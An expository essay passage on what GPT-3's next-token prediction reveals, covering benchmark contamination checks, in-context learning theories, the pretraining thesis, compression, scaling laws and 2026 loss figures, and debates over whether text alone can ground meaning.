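High scores would mean little if GPT-3 had memorised the tests. A bug had left some test material in the training text, so Brown and colleagues made a "clean" version of each benchmark and compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and full versions. To make the clean version, they removed every example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. This removed more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed.

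Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading-comprehension tests, the check flagged over 90% of examples, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage without the questions and answers. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, but its clean score was within 0.5% of the full one. Two results were more doubtful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the check flagged 29% of examples and the clean score was 3 points lower. For the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, 132 of the 273 items were in the training data, and the clean score was 2.6% lower.

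Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the clean examples in this check might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation. The check also looks for identical runs of words, so it misses pages that give the same answer in different words. This matters little for TriviaQA, which is meant to measure facts absorbed from text, but more for tests of reasoning. The researchers searched the training data separately for arithmetic problems and found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked more like failed calculation than failed recall.

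### Recognising a task or learning one

Examples in a prompt might teach GPT-3 a new skill or show it which existing skill to use. Brown and colleagues did not settle which happens, and thought the answer might vary by task. They reasoned that GPT-3 must have learned French during pretraining but may have learned some artificial tasks from the prompt. One such task was to recover a word whose letters had been separated by random punctuation marks or spaces. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Brown and colleagues thought the training data was unlikely to contain such exercises, but they could not be certain.

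The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) asked what information the 50th addition problem in a prompt could give GPT-3 that the first 49 had not. A system that can add should need only one or two examples to identify the task. But GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 65.5% with one example to 80.2% with 50, so the additional examples had some effect.

For translation, the evidence favours the view that examples help GPT-3 recognise the task. Its French-to-English score rose from 21.2 BLEU with no examples to 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. *larger language models may disappoint you*, which the same blogger signed as nost (2021), reports an investigation of the failures without examples by another pseudonymous writer, janus. The model often did not attempt a translation, and instead produced a blank line or repeated the French. A low average score could reflect either these failures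 or consistently mediocre translation. In janus's experiments, the examples seemed to help mainly by making clear that the user wanted a translation.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory. A web page usually keeps to one subject and format, so a good predictor has to work out what kind of page it is processing. Xie and colleagues proposed that a network treats a prompt in the same way and infers a hidden concept, such as a task, that its examples share. If c stands for the concept, then

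p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, c) × p(c | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts the network has learned. Each example changes p(c | prompt) by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a concept by how much better it predicts the example than the alternatives do.

For example, suppose the network initially assigns a 1% probability to the text being an English–French word list, and that a pair like "bread = pain" is 20 times as likely in such a list as elsewhere. One pair raises the probability to 17%, two raise it to 80% and three to 99%. A tenth pair would add almost nothing. On this theory, the first few examples should help a lot and later ones very little, unless the alternatives are hard to tell apart.

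Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks on artificial text. In-context learning appeared both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network. As in large language models, the order of the examples affected the results, and a prompt with no examples sometimes worked better than one with a few.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across 12 models including GPT-3. If the models had been learning the tasks from these examples, the wrong labels should have misled them. A model can still infer from a wrongly labelled film review that the inputs are reviews, that the answers are "positive" or "negative", and how the two are laid out. Min and colleagues found that this kind of information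 accounted for most of the benefit of including examples.

Tests with random labels only cover skills that a model might already have, so they cannot answer the question for every task. Later work therefore distinguishes task recognition from task learning, in which a model learns a rule that was absent from pretraining. According to earlier work cited in *AudioICL-Bench* (2026), recognition stops improving after a few examples, while learning appears in larger models and keeps improving with more examples. GPT-3's steady gains on the punctuation task are consistent with task learning.

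Each self-attention layer has several parallel units called heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified some heads that matter more for task recognition and others that matter more for task learning. The recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, and the learning heads attended more to the new input. This suggests that a model can do both at once on a single prompt.

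The Bayesian theory has problems as an exact description. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so a network that only selects among known tasks could not select one that pretraining had ruled out. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes this point but adds that a model may still complete such a task by combining smaller tasks it knows.

A second difficulty is that a language model's predictions may be less consistent than a Bayesian learner's. Suppose a model gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads. If it generates more tosses and adds them to its own prompt, its prediction should still average 60% over many runs, because it has received no new information. This is the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the data does not matter. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it. Even so, *Belief Dynamics Reveal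 the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian model to large networks and uses it to explain both prompting and direct changes to a network's internal activity.

The training data also affect which kind of learning a network relies on. *Belief Dynamics* cites Chan and colleagues (2022) among those who contrast in-context learning with "in-weights" learning, which is stored in the weights during training. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) studied pretraining data with heavy tails, in which extreme or unusual cases are fairly common. They found that such data help a network select the right task when conditions change but make it generalise less well, especially from few examples. Their experiments used mathematical processes rather than web text, so they don't show which features of the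 web gave GPT-3 its abilities.

By late 2026, the evidence supports a mixture of recognising tasks and learning them from the prompt. Recognition explains most of what examples do for familiar tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, but does not fully explain GPT-3's progress on artificial ones. Learning from a prompt remained difficult for much later models. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 500 long contexts containing knowledge they would not have had from pretraining, and 1,899 tasks that depended on it. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. This figure is weak evidence about the limits of prediction alone, because GPT-5.1 had training beyond pretraining and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

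### Do question-and-answer tests understate a predictor?

Most of these benchmarks were designed for supervised models, which are trained on the same kind of question as the test. nost argued that such tests are a poor measure of what a text predictor can do. Food at the end of a maze rewards a mouse for showing that it knows the route, but GPT-3 was rewarded only for predicting text, including the mistakes people make in it. If a prompt resembles a weak student's homework, a good predictor should continue with wrong answers. A low score may therefore mean that the prompt was unclear or suggested the wrong kind of writer.

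A reader commenting on Nostalgebraist's *gpt 3 a disappointing paper* reported that someone had closed half of GPT-3's gap on the WiC test just by changing the prompt. Lampinen (2024) found that prompting also affected comparisons with people. Earlier studies had concluded that language models handle nested grammatical structures less reliably than humans do, but they had given the humans instructions and training and the models neither. With a simple prompt, large models consistently outperformed the human results.

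Unclear prompts can also exaggerate progress. A larger model may score better because it is better at guessing what the user wants, as nost pointed out, even if it is no better at the task itself. To address this, nost proposed giving the model a direct incentive, for example by fine-tuning it on the task. Fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes WiC. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. Few-shot scores could not establish whether GPT-3 could do much more than it did with these prompts or whether most of its additional size had achieved little on these tests.

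The writer Gwern also thought the benchmarks had missed something, but was much more impressed by GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that poor prompts and the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens lowered its scores. Gwern wrote that its results on tests like LAMBADA would not lead a reader to expect its jokes, poems and working code.

It is hard to judge a model by such samples because people can choose the good ones and disagree about what they show. Nostalgebraist and Gwern had both used these models extensively, yet nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2, while Gwern saw a qualitative leap. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post objected that opinions formed in hindsight, without concrete predictions, can never be proved wrong. Benchmarks at least allow predictions that can be. In a later essay, nostalgebraist also criticised enthusiasts for relying on whether a model's writing "feels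 smart".

Brown and colleagues also tested free writing, by asking about 80 people per model to judge whether short news articles were written by a human or a machine. People judged 86% of the articles correctly when the machine was a deliberately bad model, but only 52% when it was GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. This measures how convincing the articles look, not whether they are accurate. nost added that an average can hide occasional complete failures, such as a GPT-3 plot summary in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital. Gwern proposed developing new benchmarks for flexible text generation.

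## Why would predicting text require a model of the world?

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that a system which predicts the next token well must understand the reality that produced it. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and circumstances, so to capture the statistics of their text, he reasoned, a network has to learn what in the world produces those statistics. In another conversation that year, he gave the example of predicting the culprit's name at the point in a detective novel where the detective is about to reveal it, which requires following the clues.

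Gwern calls this idea the "pretraining thesis" in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Its mathematical core is sound. The disputes are about whether it applies to finite networks trained for a finite time on finite text.

### What the best predictor has to infer

Take any context, and let p be the true probability of each possible next token and q the probability that a model gives it. The model's expected loss splits into two parts:

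−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second is the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by matching the true probabilities in every context that occurs.

Prediction can require knowledge of something outside the data. Suppose, for example, that someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The predictor receives only the results. Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

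Now suppose the first two tosses are heads. The first coin produces two heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The odds are 81 to 1 that the tosser is using the first coin, a probability of 98.8%. The best forecast of a third head is then

0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

and the uncertainty about the third toss is 0.50 bits. A predictor that still gave heads 50% would have an expected loss of 1 bit, half of it entropy and half divergence. Someone who knew which coin it was would have an expected loss of 0.47 bits, so two tosses have supplied nearly all the useful information about the coin.

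The best forecast always equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of the first coin. Anyone who has the forecast can therefore calculate that probability, so a predictor can't get the forecasts right without having that information. The pretraining thesis extends this argument to text. The hidden causes of a web page include the writer's language, opinions and knowledge, and the events the page describes. All of them affect which words come next.

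The argument covers only causes that affect the text. If one fair coin were copper and another silver, no series of tosses would reveal which was being tossed, and knowing the metal would not improve predictions. The argument does not show how much of the world affects text, especially the things people usually learn by seeing and touching.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633 = 89 × 97". The person who made the list chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that processes the page from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it. Similarly, scientists run an experiment before writing up the results, but the model has to predict those results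 without running it. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires some understanding of how that person thinks.

Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence sets no upper limit on what the training task rewards, though a network may remain far from perfect at the task. For example, if a text gives the product of large primes and then lists the primes, the product completely determines the answer, so the entropy is zero. But factoring the product takes much more calculation than a network can do for one token, so a real network has to spread its probability over many numbers.

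### Prediction as compression

The same argument is often put in terms of compression, because any predictor can be used to compress a file. Arithmetic coding, the method for doing this, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The compressed file is a number inside the final interval. The higher the probability the predictor gave the text, the wider the interval and the fewer digits the number needs. The file's length almost exactly equals the predictor's total loss when both are measured in bits. To recover the text, a second computer runs the same predictor and follows the same divisions.

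With the two coins, a predictor that always gives heads a 50% probability needs 100 bits to store 100 tosses. The best predictor infers the hidden cause of the results, which is the coin being tossed, and so needs only about 48 bits on average. Of these, 47 encode the tosses of a known coin and 1 identifies the coin.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested real networks this way in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size. The compression program gzip, which mainly looks for repeated strings, reached 32.3%. The comparison favours Chinchilla, because its training data included Wikipedia and the 8.3% doesn't count its weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as the original text.

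Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained mainly on text, also compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. The network must have picked up patterns within each file while processing it. That general ability doesn't require knowing what a photograph shows, so good compression is weak evidence for a world model in the representational sense, meaning internal variables that track what the data describe.

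### What a network learns as its loss falls

Gwern gives a rough account of what a network learns from text, and in what order. The figures are illustrative, not measurements from one training run.

| What the network has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 256 values of a byte are equally likely | 8 |
| How common each letter and the space are | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how to punctuate | 3 to 4 |
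| Which words tend to occur near each other | just under 3 |
| Word order that affects meaning, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns, and the styles of different genres | 1 to 2 |
| Everything a human reader uses to predict text | about 0.7 |

The first steps are large because they improve the prediction of nearly every character, while later steps affect only a few. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that has learned nothing about names and pronouns might give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds 1 bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the right pronoun lowers the average loss by only 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once.

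Facts about a story matter even more rarely. A network may write that a character is alive and, ten sentences later, that the same character is dead. Suppose one sentence in a thousand depends on such a fact, and knowing it saves 1 bit. If sentences are 73 characters long, the average loss falls by 0.000014 bits per character. This would be easy to miss on a graph, but at about four characters per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would include some 16 million of these sentences for the network to learn from.

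Gwern concludes that the last bits are the "deepest", because what remains to be learned is mostly reasoning, common sense and other people's motives. In a 2011 passage that *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes, Collobert, Weston and colleagues noted that simple statistical models had reached 1.46 bits per character, while Shannon had estimated that people reach between 0.6 and 1.3. They asked whether a network could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the remaining 0.2 bits or so. They were doubtful, because common phrases largely determine the cross-entropy, so they instead trained their network to score real phrases above phrases with one word replaced at random.

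Gwern also uses human prediction as a benchmark. If a model predicted every string as well as a person does, Gwern asks, how could we say that it doesn't understand? Language models matched people on average loss early. Radford and colleagues measured GPT-2's loss at 0.98 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space, the symbols Shannon had used, which is within Shannon's range for people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on the same task and found that people did worse than even the small versions of GPT-3.

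These models understood stories less well than their human competitors but made up for it by knowing word frequencies, names and stock phrases better. Gwern's condition was stricter because it required the model to match people on every string, including those that take reasoning to predict. An average loss cannot show whether a model meets that condition.

### From the ideal predictor to a real network

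Even perfect forecasts don't guarantee that the network contains a model of the world, because they could come from a lookup table, as with noughts and crosses. For histories of 20 coin tosses, the table needs about a million entries. A program that keeps a running count of heads minus tails makes the same forecasts and stores only one number. Inferring internal variables from good predictions therefore assumes that the network has found the compact solution.

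Gwern expects this because memorising works at first but becomes impractical as the number of possible sums grows. A network can store a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add, but there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. At some point, learning addition becomes the easiest way to predict all the sums on the web. GPT-3's results suggest that it had only partly learned addition. It could do more than recall answers, but its accuracy fell sharply between three-digit and four-digit sums, and someone who had fully learned the procedure would have little trouble with one more digit.

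Gwern calls the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but never found it convincing before GPT-3, because it resembled a magic trick. Predicting text might have been like several known algorithms that would solve every problem in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. There might not be enough text to teach the subtler skills, or networks might have to be impossibly large. A network might also keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason, or its design might be incapable of abstraction. The mathematics rules out none of these possibilities, since it describes only the best possible predictor. Gwern changed his mind because of the results OpenAI got when it built larger networks.

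### Scaling laws and GPT-3's loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described that record in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the loss falls smoothly as the network, the dataset and the amount of computation grow, and that each relationship is close to a power law. The GPT-3 paper extended one of these laws. Converted to bits, it is

loss per token ≈ 3.71 × C^(−0.048)

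where C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). Every tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 2.50 bits per token.

GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Gwern wrote that it had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but those figures are in different units. The first is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10. The second comes from the original formula, which gives nats, and 1.73 nats is 2.50 bits.

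The 2020 scaling-law study supports this correction. Its formula for network size predicts a loss of 2.30 nats (3.32 bits) for a model as large as GPT-2, which matches the measured perplexity of 10. For a model as large as GPT-3 with unlimited data, it predicts 2.31 bits, which is 30% lower. Gwern's two figures also come from different collections of text. On the same text, the Penn Treebank newspaper collection, the loss fell 16%, from 5.16 bits per word for GPT-2 to 4.36 for GPT-3.

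If GPT-3's new abilities came with a 16% to 30% fall in loss rather than 50%, small improvements in prediction can accompany large changes in what a model can do, as Gwern's own account of the last bits would suggest. This also makes the size of a fall in loss a poor guide to its importance.

Power laws of this form have no lower limit, so they can't hold forever if text is partly random. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor:

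loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. For a network of GPT-3's size trained on 300 billion tokens, the original fit puts E at 2.44 bits per token and adds 0.09 bits for limited size and 0.36 for limited data. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 reanalysis by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, reports errors in that fit. Its revised fit raises E to 2.62 bits and lowers the loss from limited data to 0.19, while the loss from limited size hardly changes.

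Both fits imply that a shortage of training text held GPT-3 back more than a shortage of parameters, which supports one of Gwern's doubts. It is also hard to tell how close a network is to the ideal, because the two estimates of the floor differ by 0.18 bits per token, or about 0.045 bits per character. That is more than three times what a network would gain by getting the pronoun right in every sentence like the one about Janelle. If we knew the floor exactly, a small enough gap between it and a network's total loss would prove that the network had learned such things, but the estimates are too uncertain for that.

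### The loss record of 2026

The most detailed public record of pretraining loss is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of its base models on a sample of its own code kept out of training. The losses are given as log-perplexities, which are usually in nats. If these are in nats, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 1.43 bits per token, GPT-4 about 1.31, and the newest models below 1.15. We can't compare these with GPT-3's 2.50 bits, because the test text is different and code contains many predictable stretches.

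Pachocki thinks the loss is the best single guide to a model's general intelligence. He reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 1.10 bits. He expects more new abilities at around 1 bit but doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Yudkowsky made the same point. The blogger also questions how much the lower loss contributed to the mathematical results, since many things about these models were improving at the same time.

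Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.03 bits per token each year. From February 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.23 bits per token a year, seven times as fast.

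This change has fairly ordinary explanations. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it did scale up, it also benefited from two years of accumulated research. Some of the change could also be due to the measurement. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for it. If one model splits a word into two tokens at 3 bits each and another treats it as one token at 6 bits, they predict the word equally well, but the second has twice the loss per token. Microsoft has suggested reporting bits per byte to avoid this problem.

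The loss and the abilities of finished models have also moved separately. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki for Anthropic, where the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study is now chief science officer. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it measures only the base model, and companies then train that model further by reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark results:

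| Model | Loss of the base model, in bits per token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 127 |
| o1 | 1.30 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 1.30 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.26 | 137 |

The first three had almost the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

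Even the lower bound depends on everyone training models in the usual way. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that gives probability zero to any token containing the letter Z, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as one appears. A company could build something like this to get around a limit on loss. The example also shows that a network can have an excellent model of the world and still predict badly as measured by the loss.

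When a network's loss falls on text it wasn't trained on, the network has learned new regularities, but the loss doesn't show which ones. A fall of 0.01 bits on OpenAI's code might come from learning to track the values of variables as a program runs, or from learning how the company's engineers lay out their comments. Researchers can separate the two by measuring the loss only on tokens that depend on a variable's value, just as comparing "he" with "she" tests whether a network has connected Janelle with the right pronoun.

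## Can text alone teach what words refer to?

GPT-3's training data contained many sentences about cheese but no pictures, tastes or temperatures. Researchers call the connection between words and things grounding, and Brown and colleagues listed its absence among the limits of their method. They wrote that GPT-3 did well on PIQA but had particular difficulty with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" The leading models of 2026 answer such questions easily, but developers also train most of them on images and on chosen answers, so their success doesn't clearly show what text alone can teach.

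Arguments about grounding often mix up three questions. Can a network learn from text how things in the world are related, for example that orange is closer to red than to blue? Does anything tie the word "red" to red things in particular? And would a network with both of these understand language?

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate. Understanding a sentence therefore requires working out what the speaker intends. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, which is not in the text.

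"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It has never seen the things A and B write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

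O manages small talk, because its messages only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it cannot try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well accept this. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that O's messages made sense only because A interpreted them.

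Bender and Koller use the story to claim that O doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and to predict that this ignorance will eventually show in O's messages. The prediction has fared badly. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible advice. Chatbots learn from the web, which contains survival guides and accounts of bear attacks, while O had only two people's messages to learn from.

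Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text might be enough. They replied that people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a network that has learned a general procedure, such as addition, does not need to memorise every case.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues built on the octopus argument. They pointed out that people interpret a text by forming a picture of who wrote it and why, even when nobody wrote it. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They also argued that generated text is not grounded in any model of the world, because the training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a reason to doubt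 that a language model intends to communicate anything, but it has no bearing on whether the network's internal activity tracks the things a text describes.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence that models lose their apparent understanding when researchers remove spurious cues from a test. For example, BERT's score on a test of understanding arguments fell to chance. But BERT had been fine-tuned on labelled examples for that test, and narrow labelled datasets are a common source of such cues.

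### Proofs about ideal learners

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They thought it would fail because code does not include its own outputs. One objection is that code often includes tests that state an expected result, such as the Python line `assert x == 3`, and these tests usually pass. Bender and Koller accepted that tests could provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them.

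In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out what a perfect learner could do if it could ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always get a true answer. To succeed, the learner must represent each expression in a way that determines which expressions have the same value in every context.

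Text alone can teach what expressions refer to if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string that equals it, so "2+6" and "5+3" would both get "8". If values can depend on context, this is impossible for some languages. The proof uses a family of short programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number M. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could be 1,001 or infinite, which would give different answers for larger n. However many values the learner tries, if every answer is yes, it still can't tell whether M is finite.

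This result depends on letting n grow without limit and on allowing no errors. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough. Watching a finite number of these programs run would also leave M uncertain, so the obstacle is not specific to learning from text. Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder than code, but they prove nothing about them.

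Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, obtained a more positive result. One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever it is. Imagine speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. After "John has at least two cats", such a speaker is as likely to say "John has at least one cat" as to repeat the original sentence, because both are true in all the same situations that remain possible. "John has at least three cats" is less likely, because it is true in only some of them. In symbols, x entails y exactly when

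p(xy) = p(xx)

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main proof therefore assumes speakers who balance being informative against being brief, and who gain nothing by repeating what is already clear. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. The two sides are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

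The proof also requires exact probabilities. Counting sentences in a corpus would give good enough estimates for four-word sentences if the corpus had about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require a corpus ten million times as large. A network can generalise beyond such counts, but the formula includes p(yy), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. People do this so rarely that a network could get the probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss.

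Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance on several general datasets, and it worked better with models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences were more likely to come next, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

This seems to be because people are often redundant. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. The researchers reasoned that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. Ordinary text therefore carries information about entailment, and prediction captures some of it, but the 2022 proof oversimplified how people write.

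Even someone who knew every entailment between sentences could not work out from that alone what the words refer to. If everyone swapped the words "north" and "south" throughout the language, every valid inference would still have a valid counterpart, so someone who knew only the inferences could not tell which direction "north" referred to.

### Colours and compass directions

A common reply to Bender and Koller is that text is written by people who perceive the world. People call both blood and tomatoes red because they are similar in colour, so the way people use "red" depends indirectly on light. A model trained on their writing can therefore learn some of what they learned through their senses, but not all of it, because people leave out what is obvious. Bender and Koller's example is that most dogs have four legs, but writers rarely mention it.

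In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on colour. They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people had each named 330 colour samples, and placed these names in a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then ran BERT and two similar text-only models on sentences like "the skirt is red" and extracted the internal vectors for the colour words.

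In BERT's best layer, the similarities between vectors had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the similarities between colours. Roughly, if one pair of colours looks more alike than another, their vectors are also more alike about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation. The researchers also fitted a linear map from the vectors to positions in the colour space, which explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours.

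Simple word counts captured much of this structure. Vectors based only on which words occur within three places of a colour word gave a correlation of 0.17 and a margin of 71 points. The match was worse for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army", which supports the idea that the information comes from descriptive uses. Models trained on images as well as text gave similar results in preliminary tests. Abdou and colleagues also cite studies showing that people blind from birth have a good understanding of which colours are similar.

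In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 could learn from a few examples what its words refer to in a small world. Their prompts contained grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position illustrated a direction such as "north" or "east". GPT-3 then had to name directions that the prompt had not illustrated, such as "south". In the colour version, it had to name colours from their red, green and blue values after 63 examples, mostly from one region of the colour space.

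The web contains many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 might have recalled the answers. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated each world, for example so that "north" meant east. This changes what every word refers to but keeps the relations between words. They also tried assigning the names at random, which destroys the relations too.

| GPT-3's accuracy on names without examples | Normal world | Rotated world | Random names | Guessing among the names |
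|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference to GPT-3's accuracy. GPT-3 seems to have used relations learned from text, while the examples in the prompt determined what each word referred to. The largest GPT-2 model did no better than guessing on directions. GPT-3's accuracy was still low, even though the scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The worlds were also made of text, and a grid of digits leaves out nearly everything about a landscape.

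### Comparing text models with image models

Vision models allow a test on real pictures. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation, because pictures and text are both projections of the same reality. For each picture in a set of captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped.

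Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. Their mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, which they acknowledge isn't true of captions and photographs. More detailed captions raised the score.

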